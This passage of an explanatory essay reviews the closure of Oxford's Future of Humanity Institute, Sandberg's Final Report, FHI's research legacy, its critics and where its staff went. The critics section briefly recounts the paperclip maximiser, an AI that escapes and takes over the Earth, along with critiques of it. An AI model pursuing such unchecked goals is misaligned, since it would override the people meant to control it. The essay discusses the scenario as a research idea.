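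Lack of capacity is a partly believable reason, because the faculty had struggled with FHI's hiring even before the freeze. Yet by late 2023 the institute was far smaller than in 2019 and should have needed less help. Within four months of the closure, Oxford also announced a Human-Centered AI Lab in the same faculty, promising "big-picture thinking" about AI. Ough assumes that Oxford meant the lab to replace FHI. Whether or not that is true, the faculty evidently had room for a new institute with a similar theme, so its lack of capacity for FHI at least partly reflected its priorities.

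FHI's own people also leave the email out of their explanations. Bostrom told The Guardian that FHI had suffered "a death by bureaucracy". Sandberg wrote in a personal essay, *Thoughts at the End of an Era* (2024), that FHI closed because "it did not fit in with the surrounding administrative culture". He compared Oxford to a coral reef and FHI to a fish that had outgrown its hole. These accounts fit the dates well, but neither man is a neutral witness, since Bostrom wrote the email and Sandberg had defended him in public.

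### Bostrom after Oxford

It is not clear whether Bostrom resigned from Oxford or his contract ran out. In his *Curriculum Vitae*, he gives 2024 as the end of both his professorship and his FHI directorship, but does not say how either ended. The decision not to renew the remaining staff's contracts may have covered his own. He told Ough that year that he was "a free man" and had had enough of academia.

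Since 2024 Bostrom has worked at the Macrostrategy Research Initiative, which he founded. Macrostrategy, a subject he pioneered at FHI, is the study of how present-day actions may affect humanity's long-term future. His title is principal researcher on his CV and Director of Research on his press page, *Media resources and contact information*.

A forum user checked the company register and found that the initiative dated from August 2023 and that its director had worked at FHI or GPI. If that is right, someone close to Bostrom was preparing a base outside the university in the month Oxford cleared him, before the faculty decided not to renew FHI's contracts.

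## What do the Final Report and later assessments say about the institute's legacy?

FHI's own people have written most of the assessments of its legacy and its closure. The longest assessment of its legacy is the Final Report, which Anders Sandberg wrote with input from colleagues. He warns at the start that the report is biased and has gaps. The warning is fair, since he spends more than thirty pages on FHI's research and about one on the institute's failures.

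He also credits FHI with some ideas that predate it. His list of concepts "originally invented at FHI" that have since become almost commonplace includes existential risk, astronomical waste (the argument that delay in settling space prevents a vast number of good lives, but that extinction would prevent far more) and differential technological development (building protective technologies before dangerous ones). All three go back to two papers that Bostrom published in 2002 and 2003, which FHI's closing website marks "pre-FHI".

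### Sandberg's lessons

Sandberg attributes FHI's success largely to patience. Its researchers picked neglected subjects, wrote about them before they were fashionable and stayed with them. He concludes that long-term funding with few conditions is worth more than a large sum. Much of FHI's largest award went unspent, which supports his view. He also values the mix of disciplines. FHI's staff gave technical support to the pharmacology department, went to insurance conferences and hosted artists, often with interesting results. The best operations staff joined research discussions and helped write papers.

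Sandberg's main regret is that FHI "did not invest enough in university politics". He also says it made serious mistakes in its messages to other parts of the university because it misjudged how people there would take them. He recommends finding friendly insiders who can translate between the two sides, which is close to what Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh says he did with his monthly meetings. The third failure Sandberg lists is FHI's loose structure, which the institute outgrew.

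In his personal essay, *Thoughts at the End of an Era*, Sandberg writes that FHI's members developed a shared picture of the world and the future that may have needed "more constant challenge". He therefore hopes for more institutes like FHI, with different views from one another. This admission is more worrying than the others because it concerns the research itself. Short contracts may have made the problem worse, since a researcher hoping for an extension had a reason not to argue too hard with the people who would decide on it.

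Sandberg concedes in his essay that the short contracts were "not great career-wise", but he still advises anyone founding another FHI to use them, among other things, because they let the institute take chances on people. One reader of the report objected online that they also shut out mid-career academics, who could contribute a lot but would never give up a permanent post for a temporary one. The reader added that not everyone who refuses that risk is a careerist.

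The objection seems right for senior staff. Sandberg argues for short contracts because it is difficult to fire anyone at Oxford, so an independent institute would need them much less. It could still use them to try out junior researchers, as the same reader accepted, and offer experienced staff some security.

Sandberg doubts that anyone could recreate FHI by copying its organisation. He quotes a colleague who compares such an attempt to a "cargo cult", an imitation of outward forms without whatever made the original work. The colleague thinks FHI depended on rare people and a particular intellectual culture. Sandberg advises first asking which topics matter most, then keeping the administration as well as the research focused on them.

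### What FHI originated and what it spread

Existential risk is the subject most closely associated with FHI. Fin Moorhouse, a former FHI researcher who wrote a farewell to the institute, says the term existed before Bostrom took it up, but credits him with defining it in a principled way as the loss of humanity's potential. FHI itself turned Bostrom's idea into a field, with methods, conferences and people paid to work on it.

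One of the methods estimates the chance of something that has never happened. In 2019 Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall used evidence from prehistory to put an upper limit on the risk that natural hazards will wipe out humanity. If the risk were one in 10,000 each year, a rough calculation gives our species only about a one-in-500-million chance of surviving for 200,000 years. Humans have survived about that long, so the true risk is probably much lower. Sandberg calls this a strong case that the risks people create are greater than the natural ones.

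But any surviving species will find a reassuring record in its past, because nobody could observe a history in which humanity died out. FHI's researchers also studied this bias, which Milan Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom named the "anthropic shadow" in 2010. They argued that estimates of catastrophic risk had to correct for it.

FHI also brought existential risk to a much larger audience. Boris Johnson, then Britain's prime minister, quoted Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020) in a speech to the United Nations. Sandberg overstates the book's novelty when he calls it the first book-length treatment of existential risk for a wide audience, since the astronomer Martin Rees had published *Our Final Century* in 2003. FHI more clearly deserves credit for popularising AI risk. In the subheading of *Institute That Pioneered AI ‘Existential Risk’ Research Shuts Down*, 404 Media credits FHI and Bostrom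 with having "taught the world to fear existential AI risks".

The unilateralist's curse is more plausibly an original FHI idea. Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Sandberg described it in a 2016 paper. Suppose twenty laboratories know how to make a dangerous virus, and each must decide whether to publish the recipe. Publishing would do more harm than good, but each laboratory has a 5% chance of judging otherwise. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, and one is enough to do the damage. The danger therefore grows with the number of well-meaning people who can act alone. The three philosophers suggested a principle of conformity, under which people hold back out of respect for the judgement of others in the same position. Sandberg thinks institutions that coordinate such decisions would be better still.

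This problem is closely related to the winner's curse, which economists already knew about, in which the highest bidder at an auction is often the one who has most overestimated the prize. FHI's researchers applied the idea to people trying to do good. The virus recipe is also an example of an information hazard, Bostrom's name for true information that can cause harm. Governments had kept dangerous secrets long before he wrote about the idea in 2011, but he sorted the dangers into types, and FHI staff later helped other organisations with their policies on information hazards.

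FHI's strongest claim to have founded a field is probably in AI governance, the study of how societies should manage the development and use of AI. In an early paper, Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled a race between AI developers and showed how a winner-takes-all prize could push them to put speed ahead of safety. In 2018 Allan Dafoe published a research agenda for the field. One later proposal was the "windfall clause", under which AI companies would commit in advance to sharing any extreme profits.

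People outside FHI also worked on AI governance. FHI's 2018 report on malicious uses of AI had co-authors from elsewhere, including Shahar Avin of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge and Dario Amodei, who now runs the AI company Anthropic. Ough thinks AI governance would have developed without FHI, but more slowly and with fewer trained people. That seems right, because governments could hardly have ignored the subject once AI products had hundreds of millions of users, and FHI's programme gave them a few years' head start.

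Philosophers had debated machine consciousness for decades before FHI took up the subject of digital minds. In 2006, Bostrom asked what happens to experience if a computer runs the same conscious program more than once. He concluded that it depends on how the copies run, and that there could be fractional amounts of an experience. In 2021, he and Shulman considered "super-beneficiaries", digital minds that could get far more well-being than a human from the same resources. If such minds are possible, a simple rule of maximising welfare might require humans to give them nearly everything.

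The work became more practical towards the end. Robert Long led a new FHI programme on digital minds, and in 2023 he, Patrick Butlin and their co-authors, many of whom worked outside FHI, assessed existing AI systems against leading neuroscientific theories of consciousness. Ough reports that people now take the moral status of AI more seriously, but FHI worked on the subject too briefly for anyone to say how much it contributed to that change.

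### The critics and the replies

Carla Cremer, the former research scholar, accepts that FHI's research may have been influential, but she told Ough that "a good part of it was of low quality" and perhaps even harmful to understanding global risk. Ough does not report which work she meant, so her criticism is hard to test. Some of FHI's research passed demanding review, such as a 2021 paper in *Science* on how well government measures worked against COVID-19. Other well-known work, including Eric Drexler's on AI, came out as FHI's own technical reports, and some research was never published. When staff brainstormed about threats to FHI in 2019, one suggestion was that "too much of the research ends up on private Google docs". It received ten votes, and no suggestion received more than fifteen.

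Cremer also objects that FHI treated AI, pandemics, climate change and other dangers separately. She would look instead at the people, institutions and pressures that raise the overall level of risk. Ough illustrates this with factory farming, where a few businesses take the profits while everyone shares the danger of new diseases. A pandemic specialist might recommend better protective equipment, while Cremer would start by asking why outbreaks keep happening. FHI's people usually reply that looking for underlying causes is reasonable but unlikely to produce quick results, especially for a small institute. They could also have pointed to their own work on AI races and the unilateralist's curse, which covers how incentives and the number of actors create danger, whatever the technology.

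Émile Torres has made the more hostile charge that eugenics lies behind longtermism, and others have made similar criticisms. The headline of *‘Eugenics on steroids’* (Anthony, 2024), in The Guardian, calls FHI's legacy "toxic and contested". The Center for Genetics and Society placed FHI's interest in genetic enhancement and transhumanism among "an interlocking bouquet of pernicious ideologies".

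The critics are right about much of the history. Human enhancement was FHI's first big subject, and its list of key papers includes one by Shulman and Bostrom on selecting embryos for cognitive ability. Sandberg writes that transhumanism "begat rationalism that begat effective altruism", where rationalism means an online movement devoted to clearer thinking. But FHI largely wound down its enhancement research from about 2010, because catastrophic risks and AI seemed more important. The basic argument for longtermism, that people's welfare matters equally whenever they live, also does not depend on improving anyone's genes.

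Still, longtermists want to protect humanity's potential, which requires someone to decide what that potential is. Sandberg writes that FHI did not regard the present human species as "the only or best state of being". People who dislike that view can reasonably worry about its influence on a movement that claims to speak for future generations, even if they don't believe its members are secret eugenicists.

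The Spectator's *The AI apocalypse is the least of our worries* (2025), a review of Ough's book, criticizes the fear of AI. The reviewer says it is probably "just another millennarian apocalypse cult", complains that it distracts from the harm AI already does, and compares putting numbers on one-off catastrophes to playing darts blindfolded. FHI's researchers shared some of this doubt about forecasting. They pioneered systematic surveys of AI experts' predictions, and Sandberg says the main finding was how little the experts agreed. He sees good reason to doubt that such predictions are accurate.

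Seth Baum, of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, has a narrower criticism of Bostrom's best-known thought experiment, the paperclip maximiser, in which an AI told to improve a paperclip factory ends up turning the Earth, and then parts of space, into paperclip factories. Baum told Ough that this picture of one system breaking out and taking over looks outdated, because AI seems to be heading towards many systems. He thought it a little harsh to call the idea a mistake, since hardly any meaningful AI existed when Bostrom was promoting it, and said it might still prove correct. Drexler had made a related criticism inside FHI in 2019, arguing that a collection of specialised AI services could do most of what people want without a single agent pursuing its own goals.

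*Superintelligence* may have encouraged the people it was meant to warn, which is the most uncomfortable possibility for FHI. Sam Altman wrote in February 2015 that the book was "the best thing I've seen" on AI risk, and he co-founded OpenAI later that year. Ough suggests that Altman and others might have been less aware of the power of advanced AI if Bostrom had described it less vividly. But at least one leading laboratory did not need the book to get started, because DeepMind existed before it came out. DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis spoke at FHI's conference in January 2011, where an early manuscript was circulating.

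Safety research could have similar side effects. After spending time at FHI, Jan Leike and Paul Christiano helped create reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. The method improved how AI systems behaved, which also made them far easier to sell.

When Ough asked whether FHI had been a success, Bostrom answered with the old line about the French Revolution, that it is "too early to tell". Sandberg makes the same comparison in his essay. Bostrom was more confident that FHI had helped humanity to think about its future. Both men may be right about the very long run, but people deciding whether to fund a similar institute cannot wait that long.

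### Where the people and the work went

FHI's former staff have mostly stayed in the same field. Ord and Moorhouse went to Forethought, a non-profit in Oxford that studies the transition to advanced AI. It is independent of the university and also employs Will MacAskill. *Fin Moorhouse*, a profile on the website of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, lists him as a research fellow there and as a speaker at an April 2026 event on AI policy.

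Sandberg joined the Mimir Center for Long Term Futures Research in Stockholm. As FHI closed, he wrote that he hoped the center could become something like FHI for all of northern Europe. Armstrong co-founded a start-up that is trying to build safe AI, and Drexler continues to work on AI governance and strategy. By 2025, dozens of other alumni had gone to AI companies, think tanks and government agencies. That year, Ough also described GovAI as helping to shape how society manages AI.

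Some of FHI's work had moved elsewhere long before the closure. In the Oxford Martin School programme on future technology, which began in 2011, Carl Frey and Michael Osborne estimated that automation might threaten 47% of jobs. Sandberg calls the figure widely cited and widely misunderstood. Their research continued in the School's later programmes on employment and the future of work.

Ough's assumption that Oxford meant the Human-Centered AI Lab to replace FHI looks doubtful. The University of Oxford's announcement, *Launch of new Human-Centered AI Lab*, does not mention FHI. The lab also seems to have launched slightly later than he suggests, as Daily Nous' *New “Human-Centered AI Lab” at Oxford* (2024) reported the launch on 6 September, nearly five months after the closure.

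Judging by its own description, HAI Lab is quite different from FHI. It wants to build a "philosophy-to-code pipeline" that turns philosophical ideas about reason and autonomy into open-source software. One project is a program that models a theory of human reasoning, and another tests whether language models make the same reasoning errors as people. A few of its researchers work on AI safety, but its mission does not include existential risk or the far future. The lab belongs to the Institute for Ethics in AI, which, according to Daily Nous, opened within the Faculty of Philosophy in 2020. The faculty therefore had another institute for AI research years before it closed FHI, and the lab looks more like an addition to that institute than a replacement for FHI.

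Its funder, the Cosmos Institute, has somewhat different politics. It wants AI to promote decentralisation and objects to "controlling people from the top down", whereas Bostrom argued in 2019 that some future technologies might devastate civilisation unless the world coordinated in the right way.
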